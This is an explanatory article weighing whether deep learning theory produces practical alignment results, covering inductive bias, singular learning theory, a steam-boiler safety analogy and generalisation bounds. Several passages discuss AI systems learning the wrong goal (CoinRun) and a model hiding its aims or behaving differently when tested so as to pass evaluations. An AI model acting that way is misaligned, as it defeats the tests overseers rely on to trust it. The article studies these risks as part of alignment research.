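# Does the science of deep learning produce practical alignment results, and how often should it be expected to?

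## What is the science of deep learning, and what would count as a practical alignment result?

The science of deep learning studies the general principles that govern how neural networks learn and how they behave on inputs outside their training. Neural networks underlie today's general-purpose AI systems. The people who build them found most of their methods by trial and error, and theory still plays little part in their daily work. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) concedes this but argues that a theory is coming. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, have taken up this science hoping it will help them. Whether it has helped depends largely on what counts as help.

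### How a network learns, and what its training leaves open

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. A large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, determines what the arithmetic does. In a language model, the input represents a stretch of text and the output gives probabilities for what comes next.

Simon and colleagues describe any deep learning system by four ingredients: an architecture (the layout of the arithmetic), a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The task is expressed as a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the right ones. The learning rule is usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. SGD takes a small random sample of the data, finds the direction that would lower the loss for each weight, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. In symbols,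 θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ(t) is all the weights at step t, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and outputs w times its input. Its only training example pairs the input 4 with the correct output 4, and the loss is the squared error, (4w − 4)². At w = 0 the loss is 16 and its slope is −32, so a step with η = 0.01 raises w to 0.32, and the loss falls to about 7.4. Further steps bring w close to 1. Training a large language model repeats this with billions of weights. Researchers can record every weight and gradient along the way, but Simon and colleagues think training is hard to understand because so many numbers affect one another in complex ways.

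A low loss on the training data is only a means to good behaviour on the new inputs that users bring. How a trained network behaves on new inputs is called generalisation. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example in which the training data don't determine the answer for a new input. Inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the arithmetic wraps round at 19 as a clock's does at 12. The training data map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess the function f₁(x) = x, which maps 0 to 0. But f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the data equally well, because the added product is zero at all three training points. At 0 the product is −352, which wraps round to 9, so f₂ maps 0 to 9. Altogether 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the three examples, and they divide evenly among the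 nineteen possible outputs for 0.

It is hard to say in what sense f₁ is simpler than f₂. Straight lines form a small family, with 361 members in this setting, but f₂ belongs to a family of the same size. Low degree is the obvious measure of simplicity for polynomials, but it would be a very poor guide to a rule as plain as "round down to the nearest ten".

So something besides fit to the data has to determine the choice, which computer scientists call inductive bias. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes Tom Mitchell's classic definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", other than consistency with the training examples. A neural network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, starting weights and learning rule together, rather than being written down explicitly, and much of the science of deep learning is about finding out what it is.

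The same ambiguity can affect what a system aims at. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, much as f₁ and f₂ have the same loss. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained program could miss it and carry on to the end of the level. This happened less often when more of the training levels had the coin somewhere else.

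Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined it as an AI trying to do what you want it to do. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it more broadly to include human values and norms, and the intentions may be those of users or society. Under both definitions, alignment is different from competence. A chatbot that gets its arithmetic wrong may simply be bad at arithmetic. The CoinRun program was good at the game but had learned the wrong goal, a failure that Bengio and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation.

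### What belongs to the field

*Science of deep learning a technical agenda*, written in 2022 by the alignment researcher Marius Hobbhahn, defines the science, roughly by his own account, as "understanding DL systems and how they learn concepts". He did not coin the name, and he thought the agenda was promising for alignment but wasn't sure. Much of the agenda describes a research method. A researcher picks a phenomenon, such as grokking, in which a network abruptly starts to get new inputs right long after it has fitted its training data. She finds out when it happens and when it doesn't, looks inside the network for what changes, and then states a hypothesis, not necessarily a mathematical one, that is precise enough for two people to agree on an experiment to test it. One of Hobbhahn's marks of success was the ability to predict, before training a network, whether it will learn a given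 property.

He did not think everything under this heading mattered for alignment. How Adam differs from SGD was his example of a question that belongs to the science but bears only vaguely on alignment. Adam is a widely used variant of SGD that scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients.

The example is a little dated. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) complain in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the field has judged learning rules mainly by how fast they train, when the choice of rule also changes what kind of solution training finds. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to separate one cluster of points on the left from two on the right, one high and one low. Plain gradient descent produced a straight boundary that ignored the vertical coordinate, while Adam produced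 a bent boundary closer to the best possible one. They proved the difference for simplified versions of the two rules. They also tested image and text datasets with a spurious cue, meaning one that goes with the right answer in training but not reliably afterwards, like a coin that always lies at the right-hand end in training. Networks trained with Adam held up better on these datasets than networks trained with SGD.

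These differences may not show up in test scores. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial time series, finds that the learning rule can determine which function a network computes even when test errors are statistically indistinguishable. Hobbhahn could still object that classifiers and financial data are far removed from the aims of an AI system, and he would be right on this evidence. But Adam and SGD differ at least partly in inductive bias, which is the part of the science that alignment researchers care about most.

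The 2023 post *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* says the field has no canonical boundaries and calls inductive bias arguably its central sub-topic. One sceptic, commenting on Hobbhahn's agenda, called the field's name an umbrella for statistical learning theory, the study of loss landscapes and much else. The mathematical part of the field is deep learning theory, which is studied mostly in universities. Within it, Simon and colleagues propose the name "learning mechanics" for a physics-like theory of training that predicts averages and other aggregate quantities rather than individual weights.

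Mechanistic interpretability overlaps with all this. Its practitioners try to explain the behaviour of a network, usually one that is already trained, by the computations inside it. Simon and colleagues liken it to biology, and learning mechanics to physics. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most interpretability work studies what computations a model performs, whereas a science of training would study why those computations developed. Some work does both. Induction heads are small circuits that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in its text. Researchers found them by looking inside models, and also found that they form abruptly, early in training. Hobbhahn counted interpretability as a large part of the science of deep learning, while his critic treated the two as separate and thought interpretability was the better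 use of an alignment researcher's time.

Ordinary engineering is easier to separate from the science of deep learning, in principle, because an engineer who changes a training recipe and sees a benchmark score rise can stop without finding out why. Biderman and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO". The company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied, but the model was still as biased as before, and the fix didn't explain how it had become biased.

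Scaling laws, the curves that forecast a language model's final loss from its size and the computing power used to train it, are a harder case. They predict well, and laboratories use them to plan training runs. But as Biderman and colleagues point out, one can fit a curve to past runs without understanding what drives it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds relatively few theories in deep learning that extrapolate reliably to very different conditions.

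### Hits, and a scale for results

Some of the alignment researchers who back this science expect most of it to produce nothing useful. Their strategy is hits-based, which means they expect most projects to fail but a few "enormous successes" to do enough good to make up for the rest. *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016), an essay for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, explains the approach. Karnofsky was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail. He compares two grants of $1 million, one that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths and one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Someone who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between them, since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. The argument works only if the successes are large enough and likely enough to make up for the failures, and both their size and their likelihood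 are hard to estimate for research.

The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has restated the idea more cautiously. Its *Hits-Based Giving* says that its models and intuitions probably err towards optimism, which is a practical reason to prefer the safer of two grants that look equal on paper. The funder also avoids projects when it cannot tell what success would look like. But people can disagree about what counts as success. For example, its funding for gene-drive research against malaria has advanced the science but has not yet saved any lives, so a geneticist might call it a success when a malaria charity might not.

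Claims about the science of deep learning run into the same difficulty. A five-step scale, devised for this reference and not standard in the field, helps distinguish them. The CoinRun examples for steps 2 to 5 are hypothetical.

1. **An explanation after the fact.** The program ran past the coin because "go right" had always paid in training.
2. **A prediction that experiment confirms.** Before training begins, a researcher states how many levels with a displaced coin it will take to teach the program to seek the coin, and the number turns out right.
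3. **A tool that other researchers use.** Someone devises a measurement that tells a coin-seeking network from a right-going one without playing the game, and people outside the original team adopt it.
4. **A technique that developers or auditors use on deployed models.** A company trains its product with the method, or an auditor checks the product with it.
5. **A justified assurance about behaviour that nobody has yet observed.** There are good grounds for saying what the program will do in levels unlike any that anyone has tried.

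A method can reach step 4 without going through the earlier steps. Engineers may find it by trial and error and never learn why it works, in which case the science of deep learning didn't produce it. The method must also be used for alignment. AI companies use scaling laws every day, for example, but mostly to plan more capable models.

Biderman and colleagues have their own ladder, which runs from predicting the outcome of training, to intervening during training, to designing a procedure that reliably gives the properties one wants. They treat these abilities as signs of understanding, and understanding as the goal. For someone who wants safer AI systems, the abilities matter more than the understanding, so the upper steps of this report's ladder concern use.

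Step 5 demands something different from the other steps. AI developers already write safety cases, which Bengio and colleagues define as structured arguments, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Such an argument can rest largely on tests, but tests, like the three training points above, are compatible with any number of answers in untested situations. Predicting which answer a network will give there requires knowing something about its inductive bias.

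People who disagree about whether this science has produced "results" often have different steps in mind. A theorist whose calculation has been confirmed by an experiment has reached step 2 and may reasonably call that a result. Simon and colleagues defend the usefulness of theory by citing rules for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones, methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, and better optimisers. Those are at steps 3 and 4, though most of them help with performance more than alignment. Someone who worries about a system that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards can accept all of this and still see no result, because nothing below step 5 addresses that worry. In the ordinary sense of the term, a practical alignment result starts at step 4. Step 3 is borderline, since alignment researchers have practical needs too.

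## Why might alignment need a theory of training?

An assurance about behaviour that nobody has yet observed is the hardest thing to ask of alignment research, and it is where a theory of training looks most necessary. The case for one is a short argument:

1. Training data leave open how a network will behave in situations unlike those in training.
2. The network's inductive bias settles what the data leave open.
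3. Tests cannot fill the gap, because some situations have not arisen yet and a model may recognise others as tests.
4. So anyone who wants assurance about those situations needs a theory that predicts how networks generalise.

### From data to behaviour

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes this case most fully. Developers now align models by fine-tuning them on examples of good answers, training them on people's preferences between answers, or having them learn from written principles. Each method works by changing the data the model learns from. The data shape the network's representations and algorithms, and those internal structures determine how the model behaves on new inputs. Nobody understands either step well. Networks with the same loss can have different internal structures and so behave differently on new inputs, as the polynomials f₁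 and f₂ do.

This alone proves little, since people also trust bridges and aspirin on limited evidence. Networks usually generalise well too, or people wouldn't use them. The concern is that training might favour the wrong continuation where a mistake would do serious harm. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues go beyond the clock-arithmetic example and argue that training may settle on something simpler than the right behaviour, even if the data single out that behaviour by giving it alone the lowest possible loss.

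Their reasoning comes from singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. A Bayesian learner gives every setting a probability and revises it as examples arrive. Suppose that one region of settings, U, holds a simple solution that is slightly wrong, and another region, V, holds a complex solution that is right. If the smaller terms cancel, then after n examples

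log(odds of U over V) = Δλ · log n − Δℓ · n

where Δℓ is the amount by which U's average loss exceeds V's, and Δλ is the amount by which V's complexity exceeds U's. SLT measures complexity by the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. In the simplest cases λ is half the number of independent directions in which a change to the weights raises the loss, as the mathematician Daniel Murfet, another author of the paper, explains in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024).

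Suppose, using invented numbers, that V has 20 such directions and U has 10, so that Δλ = 10 − 5 = 5, and that U's loss is worse by 0.01. At 1,000 examples the log odds are about 34.5 − 10 = 24.5, which overwhelmingly favors U, the wrong solution. The odds become even at roughly 4,200 examples, and V, the right solution, is more likely after that.

SGD is not a Bayesian learner, so the argument also depends on the hypothesis that further training steps act like further examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment on small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, in which training approached a simple solution before moving to a complex one. However, the simple solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised its training tasks. A preference for simplicity helps when the behaviour people want is the simple one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect the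 opposite in alignment, because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a shortcut that complies on most training examples could be much simpler. That seems plausible, though they offer no measurement of it.

Murfet also worries that a model may keep its skills but lose its good conduct when it is given data very different from its training data. Some patterns, such as arithmetic, explain much of the training data, and a model may learn them deeply. The good conduct that developers add late in training explains much less. Murfet considers this an open theoretical question and thinks researchers are "quite in the dark" about SGD's inductive biases in general.

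Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI, thinks testing could not make up for this ignorance. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he compares it to letting Bob play dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country. The townspeople can still overpower Bob, so his good conduct there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, no laboratory can safely reproduce the situation of an AI system that really could seize power. A model that was hiding its aims would also pass any test it recognised.

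But theories have to make the same leap. Soares's own example is Newtonian mechanics, which had passed an enormous number of checks and would still misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. Hobbhahn has suggested that a good theory of deep learning would be like nuclear physics, which lets a physicist predict what a bomb will do without exploding one. Yet the physicists of 1945 did explode one in the desert first, because they weren't sure the design would work. Researchers could check a theory of generalisation only in situations they had already observed, and would then have to trust it the first time the stakes were real. The theory could still give them a reason to think that the new situation resembles the old ones in the respects that matter.

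So the conclusion is a little too strong for its premises. Assurance at step 5 of the ladder requires more than good test results, but the addition doesn't have to be a general theory. Developers could instead put guardrails around a system, or examine one trained network closely without knowing how training produces networks in general. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues include that kind of examination in their programme. They call it "learning to read" and list it alongside "learning to write", which means choosing data for their known effect on the model.

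Soares adds that a theory could help regulators. If one company says that its model rarely uses bad words, and another says that its evaluations found no ability to deceive, officials have no way to tell which claim justifies a licence. He thinks they might be able to tell if researchers had competing theories that had made successful predictions, and could begin to agree on which were sound.

### How much to assume about future systems

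The systems that worry people most don't exist yet, so any theory of them has to start from assumptions. The forum post *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* describes a trade-off between robustness and tractability. The more a researcher assumes about future systems, the more she can prove about them or show by experiment. But each added assumption could be wrong, which could make the result irrelevant.

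Agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed agents of any kind, assumes very little. Much of its older work supposed only that a future system would maximise the expected value of some objective. According to the post, this work helped frame the alignment problem but made little progress towards solving it, and MIRI, its main home, has partly abandoned it. Trial and error on present-day chatbots assumes much more, and produces techniques that might suddenly fail as capabilities grow. Soares calls such a failure a "sharp left turn", the phrase used in the post's title. As a middle course, the post proposes assuming only that future systems will be neural networks trained by gradient descent, the family of learning rules that includes SGD.

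One of the post's examples shows how this assumption might be useful. According to the quantization model of neural scaling, a hypothesis from the physicist Max Tegmark's laboratory, a network learns discrete skills one after another, roughly in order of usefulness. If so, a small and very useful "core of intelligence" is unlikely to appear suddenly late in training, because the network would have learned it earlier. Neither the premise that a system has goals nor a finding about one chatbot would be enough to support this conclusion. But the post treats the hypothesis as unconfirmed, and other researchers dispute it. The post also concedes that this science will never determine which goals an AI system ought to have.

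A reply printed with the post argues that human values would have to survive both the arrival of a very capable transformer and whatever that transformer builds. Its successor might be a hand-coded search program, or a network trained by the human brain's learning rule, and a theory of gradient descent wouldn't apply to either. Hobbhahn expected in 2022 that deep learning would last at least another decade, and the leading systems of 2026 are still neural networks trained by gradient descent. This gives his assumption some support, but it can't settle what such systems will build later. A defender could say that a trustworthy first generation would help make the second one trustworthy. That may be true, but no result about SGD supports it.

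Much of the existing mathematics also needs more assumptions than "a neural network trained by SGD" provides. Most of SLT's results are about Bayesian learning, and Murfet says that extending them to SGD has no rigorous justification yet. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, breaks another common assumption because those actions change the data the model sees next. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to be a key part of training future models. A theorist who takes the middle course therefore tends to add assumptions until the mathematics works, and each one reopens the question of whether the result applies to real systems.

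### The steam-engine analogy

Jesse Hoogland, who co-wrote *You Are What You Eat*, uses the history of steam engines to argue that theory is needed in his 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. In the early nineteenth century, engineers were improving steam engines by trial and error and running them at higher pressures. After a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich in 1817, a House of Commons committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics explained what the engineers had been doing only later, by roughly two to five decades in Hoogland's account. He compares the committee's recommendations to today's guardrails and evaluations, and sees the UK AI Security Institute's research requests as a modern call for theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make the stronger claim that a deeper understanding of thermodynamics "became necessary to ensure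 safety".

Boiler safety seems to have owed less to thermodynamics than this suggests. Physicists had formulated its two main laws by the early 1850s, and those laws explain how much work an engine can get out of heat. At most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat can become work, where T₁ and T₂ are the absolute temperatures of the hot and cold sides. With steam at 450 kelvin and a condenser at 300, that is a third. The formula shows why hotter engines were worth building, but those engines needed higher pressures, so if anything it encouraged more dangerous designs.

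Whether a boiler bursts depends on the strength of its metal and the stress on it. The stress in the wall of a thin cylinder is the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness. A typical boiler on an American river steamboat was 42 inches across, with iron a quarter of an inch thick. At 110 pounds per square inch, the legal limit after 1852, the stress was 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25 = 9,240 pounds per square inch. Rust that removed half the thickness would double the stress, and the trade magazine Design World gives rust as the most common cause of explosions.

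Finding the causes of the Norwich boiler explosion and proposing a remedy didn't require deep theory either. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the MP who called for an inquiry blamed a boiler made of cast iron mixed with other metals. After the inquiry, he said eleven people had died and added a second cause, a man who had insisted on loading the safety valve. His bill asked for certified wrought-iron boilers and such valves "as experience had shown to be necessary".

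Leveson separates the two kinds of knowledge in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). She writes that engineers quickly learned thermodynamics but for decades had little idea how pressure built up in a boiler, what corrosion did to it or why it exploded. Their safety devices didn't work until they understood these things, well after the middle of the century. This supports the view that safety needs understanding, but the understanding needed here was of boilers rather than thermodynamics.

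The British figures roughly fit her dates. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980), gives 209 recorded deaths from boiler explosions in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Better recording explains some of the increase, but from about 1840 deaths also rose faster than the horse-power in use. Deaths fell from about 1870, to 33 in 1885, while the use of boilers grew quickly. Bartrip finds the fall hard to explain. The possible causes he lists include mild steel, better riveting, private inspection, medical care and an 1880 law on employers' liability, but not thermodynamics. Inspection can't explain the whole fall, since in 1870 it covered fewer than 20,000 of at least 100,000 boilers, and the inspected ones may have belonged mostly to owners who were careful anyway.

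The American evidence is better because it accounts for the amount of travel. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates that explosions on western river steamboats fell from about 0.08 per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.008 in 1852. Most of the fall came from gradual improvements in equipment and management. An 1838 law required inspections but set no standards for them, and it had no detectable effect. An 1852 law required a yearly water-pressure test at one and a half times working pressure. In 1853 the rate was about 0.002, compared with the nearly 0.010 expected from the earlier trend.

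Research also played a part in this. Between 1831 and 1836 the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to experiment on boilers, and blew some up in a quarry. Its team disproved the popular belief that water inside a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded, and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government support for such research and for spreading its results may have done more for safety than regulation did. But the team studied one kind of failure, and finished well before physicists had the laws of thermodynamics.

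Comprehensive codes came much later. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* says the society's first Boiler Code, which set rules for construction and working pressures, dates from 1914. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) says that for many decades progress on pressure vessels was "largely empirical", with designers and operators learning from accidents.

The boiler example therefore supports targeted experiments, better materials and compulsory testing over a general theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also mention nuclear reactors, which suit their purpose better because physicists had much of the theory of chain reactions before anyone built a reactor.

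Still, the differences between boilers and AI systems mostly support Hoogland's position. Engineers could learn from explosions because each one destroyed a factory or a ship at worst, whereas the accidents that alignment researchers fear most might leave nobody able to learn from them. A boiler also behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present, while an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. And engineers knew that pressure was the quantity to increase, so a test at one and a half times working pressure was informative about every lower pressure. Nobody knows what the corresponding quantity would be for a language model, or whether there is one. Even a modest theory that identified it would make tests much more informative.

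### Neglect, slowness and capabilities

The sceptic who commented on Hobbhahn's agenda objected on more practical grounds. Academics already study why deep learning works, and none of their many approaches has settled the question, so the sceptic considered the field neither neglected nor, on its record, tractable. Hobbhahn had accepted the point about neglect as a reasonable ground for doubt, but he also thought alignment researchers could benefit from the academic work by taking nearly finished findings and working out what they meant for safety. This is a good reply where academics are asking the right question. However, much of their theory is about why networks do well on new data of the same kind as their training data, and the alignment argument concerns data of a different kind.

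Hobbhahn also conceded that progress had been slower than most people would have hoped. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede more, calling it "quite plausible" that the degree of understanding needed for safety is out of reach. In response, they cite the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who in 1926 defended studying the insides of stars, which no telescope could see. The later success of that work is encouraging, but one example can't show how often such attempts succeed. Murfet observes that theory produces results unevenly, since a single breakthrough can explain many experiments at once. He is probably right, but the same argument would also defend any field that had produced no results.

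In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares worries that successful research would also make AI more capable. He predicts that the inside of a language model is a mess of hacks and coincidences. Anyone who understood it well enough to aim the system could also tidy it up, which would make the system more capable. He guesses that it is easier to see what limits an architecture's performance than to see where its aims have gone wrong, so the first big gains in capability would come before the first big gains in alignment. He advises stopping the construction of such systems altogether. His fallback is to make AI a science again, but only if someone can keep the science from causing a catastrophe before it solves alignment. Deep learning theory has already produced one example of the kind of result that worries him. μP, a rule for carrying training settings from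 small networks to large ones, mainly serves capabilities.

Hobbhahn, by contrast, thought the science of deep learning has a defender's advantage, meaning that it helps alignment more than capabilities. He gave little direct argument for this. The best support in his writing is his observation that machine-learning research rewards higher scores far more than explanations, and that models have kept improving anyway. This suggests that developers can improve models without the understanding alignment researchers want, but it doesn't show that they wouldn't use that understanding if they had it.

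Murfet gave a more conditional answer on AXRP. He argued that if AI can reach dangerous capabilities without deep new insight, a little more theory adds little to the danger. But if progress stalls for lack of theory, better theory might restart it, and he would have to reconsider. As of 2024 he thought capabilities had needed "essentially no theory", while alignment hadn't benefited tremendously from empirical work, though he allowed that the big laboratories might be right to disagree. He also said it would be extremely embarrassing to face disaster and then learn that a fairly small number of people, thinking hard for a few years, could have averted it.

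No such stall has appeared since, so by Murfet's own test the research still looks fairly safe, even if μP makes "essentially no theory" an exaggeration. But if AI can become dangerous without theorists' help, then although they do little harm, they may also have very little time, which makes the slowness of their field a serious drawback. A long stall would give them the time, but Soares's objection would then be hardest to answer.

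## What has deep learning theory achieved since its classical programme failed?

The charge of slowness fits deep learning theory well. Theorists spent years trying to prove, from general facts about a network and its learning rule, that the network would do well on new data, and this programme failed. Two papers, from 2016 and 2019, persuaded many of them that the usual kind of proof could not work. The theory developed since then looks more like physics. Its predictions are narrower, but experiments have confirmed several of them, and at least one has helped people train large models.

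### What a generalisation bound promises

A generalisation bound is a proven limit on the gap between a network's error on its training examples and its error on new examples from the same source. Classical proofs ignore most of what happens in training. Theorists consider every function the network could compute (the hypothesis class) and ask how likely any of them is to do well on the training examples by luck. This is very unlikely if there are few functions and many examples.

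Suppose the class has H functions and there are n examples. By a textbook result, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function's error on new data lies within

√( (ln H + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

of its training error. With 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.023. A function that gets 1% of the training examples wrong will therefore get at most about 3.3% of new ones wrong, however the theorist came to choose it.

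For a small image classifier with 1,649,402 weights, each stored in 32 bits, the number of possible networks is 2 to the power of about 53 million. With 50,000 training images, the formula gives a bound of 19, or 1,900 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the bound is true but useless, and theorists call it vacuous.

Theorists also had subtler measures than the number of functions in the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity is how well, on average, the best function in the class can match labels chosen by coin toss. These measures also gave vacuous bounds for deep networks. But in *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan, who entered the field in early 2016, recalls a mood of "cautious optimism". Theorists expected to find some other measure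 by which real networks were simple.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ended most of that optimism with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, which left no relationship between images and labels to learn. They then trained ordinary networks on this data without adjusting any settings.

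The networks fitted the random labels anyway. One, a small version of a design called Inception, had the 1,649,402 weights of the example above. Trained on the true labels, it classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of new ones correctly. Trained on random labels, it still got 100% of the training images right but only 9.78% of new ones, about what guessing would achieve. Zhang and colleagues wrote that random labels lengthened training by only a "small constant factor", which Chan puts at 1.5 to 3.5. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.20% of the random labels. Networks could even fit labels attached to images of pure noise.

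This makes any bound that depends only on the hypothesis class, the learning rule and the number of examples too loose to be useful, since these were the same in both CIFAR-10 runs. In the random-label run, the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data was about 90 percentage points. A bound that covers this gap must also allow a gap of 90 points in the true-label run, where the actual gap was 14. Rademacher complexity is especially unhelpful because, by definition, it measures how well the class can fit random labels. Uniform stability, which measures how much the result can change when one training example is swapped for another, does not depend on what the labels are, so it cannot distinguish the two runs either.

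Regularisation seems to explain only part of the networks' accuracy on new images. Regularisers are additions to training, such as a penalty on large weights, that discourage complicated solutions. When Zhang and colleagues switched them off, the Inception network's accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet it fell further, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but guessing would score 0.1%. Regularisers also didn't reliably prevent memorising. The ImageNet network still learned 91.18% of the random labels with two of them on, although AlexNet, an older design, failed to fit random labels with a penalty on large weights.

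*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still states the puzzle in much the same form: the learning algorithm has no simple class of models, yet it generalises well.

### A classifier that memorises noise and still works

The obvious response was to let the bound depend on the trained weights, for instance on how large they were or how far they had moved from their starting values. Networks that have learned real labels tend to score better on such measures than networks that have memorised random ones, so the two could get different bounds.

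Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how these newer bounds changed as the training set grew. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With m training examples, error on new digits fell roughly as m^−0.43, while the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, sixteen times as much data would cut the error by about 70% but make the bounds more than six times as large. The bounds scaled better when each training step used a larger sample of the data, but a good explanation of generalisation should also hold when the samples are small.

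They also proved that in some cases no bound of the classical type can succeed. Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs have two parts. A short part carries a signal that reveals the class, and a much longer part is random noise, different for every input. After one training step, the classifier's weights hold the signal together with the sum of all the noise in the training set. Call its score positive when it gives the right answer. With the numbers in their construction, the parts of the score are roughly these:

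| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| A new example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| A training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier has memorised the training noise, but this does no harm on new examples, because their noise is almost unrelated to it. If the noise in every training example is reversed, though, the classifier gets all of them wrong, and this reversed dataset was exactly as likely to occur as the original. Classical bounds rest on uniform convergence, which means they must hold for all functions in the class at once, on nearly every dataset. They therefore have to allow for the reversed dataset, and so for a gap of almost 100% between the error on a dataset and the error on new data, even though the classifier is rarely wrong on new data. Restricting the class to the good classifiers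 that training produces doesn't help.

Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same behaviour in a neural network they trained to tell points on one sphere from points on a slightly larger one. It classified most new points correctly but misclassified every point in a dataset built from its training examples to make it fail. They conjectured that SGD finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities around the training points.

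Their proof does not cover networks trained with explicit regularisation, and other theorists have proved useful bounds for networks that they first compressed or otherwise altered. But in *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, Chan writes that the field still lacks a result that explains why ordinary networks generalise. On the five-step scale, the two papers removed explanations from step 1 without supplying a better one.

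The failure of the classical programme mattered less for alignment than it might seem, because even a perfect generalisation bound would have guaranteed the CoinRun program's success only on new levels with the coin at the far right, where it did well anyway. But the random-label experiment shows that auditors cannot tell from a network's design and training recipe whether it has learned a rule or memorised its training examples. They have to look at the data, the trained weights or the behaviour.

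### Two ways to make a network infinitely wide

Physicists often find it easier to describe a gas of infinitely many particles than one of fifty. Theorists tried the same simplification with neural networks by letting the number of neurons in a layer, N, grow without limit. The outcome depended on how they scaled the output. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron computes something from the input, and the network adds up the N results and multiplies the total by either 1/√N or 1/N.

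Before training, the N contributions are random and mostly cancel, so their sum is about √N in size. Multiplying by 1/√N brings the output to about 1, which seems the natural choice. During training, however, the neurons can all move in a helpful direction together. If each weight moves by d, the sum changes by about N × d. After multiplication by 1/√N, that is a change of √N × d in the output, so changing the output by 1 takes a movement of only 1/√N per weight. With the multiplier 1/N, the same change takes a movement of about 1. With 10,000 neurons, the difference is large:

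| For N = 10,000 | Multiplier 1/√N | Multiplier 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | about 1 | about 0.01 |
| Movement of each weight that changes the output by 1 | about 0.01 | about 1 |
| What each neuron responds to | almost unchanged | changes during training |

(The multiplier 1/N also shrinks the gradients, so the learning rate has to grow with N to produce movements of that size.)

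The left-hand column leads to the neural tangent kernel. Because the weights barely move, a straight-line approximation around their starting values describes the network throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This is equivalent to ordinary linear regression. The network's behaviour depends on the kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), which measures how much a training step on the example x′ changes the network's answer at x. In a result at step 2, Simon and colleagues report that theorists can use the kernel to predict how well such a network will do on new data, and that the predictions match experiments.

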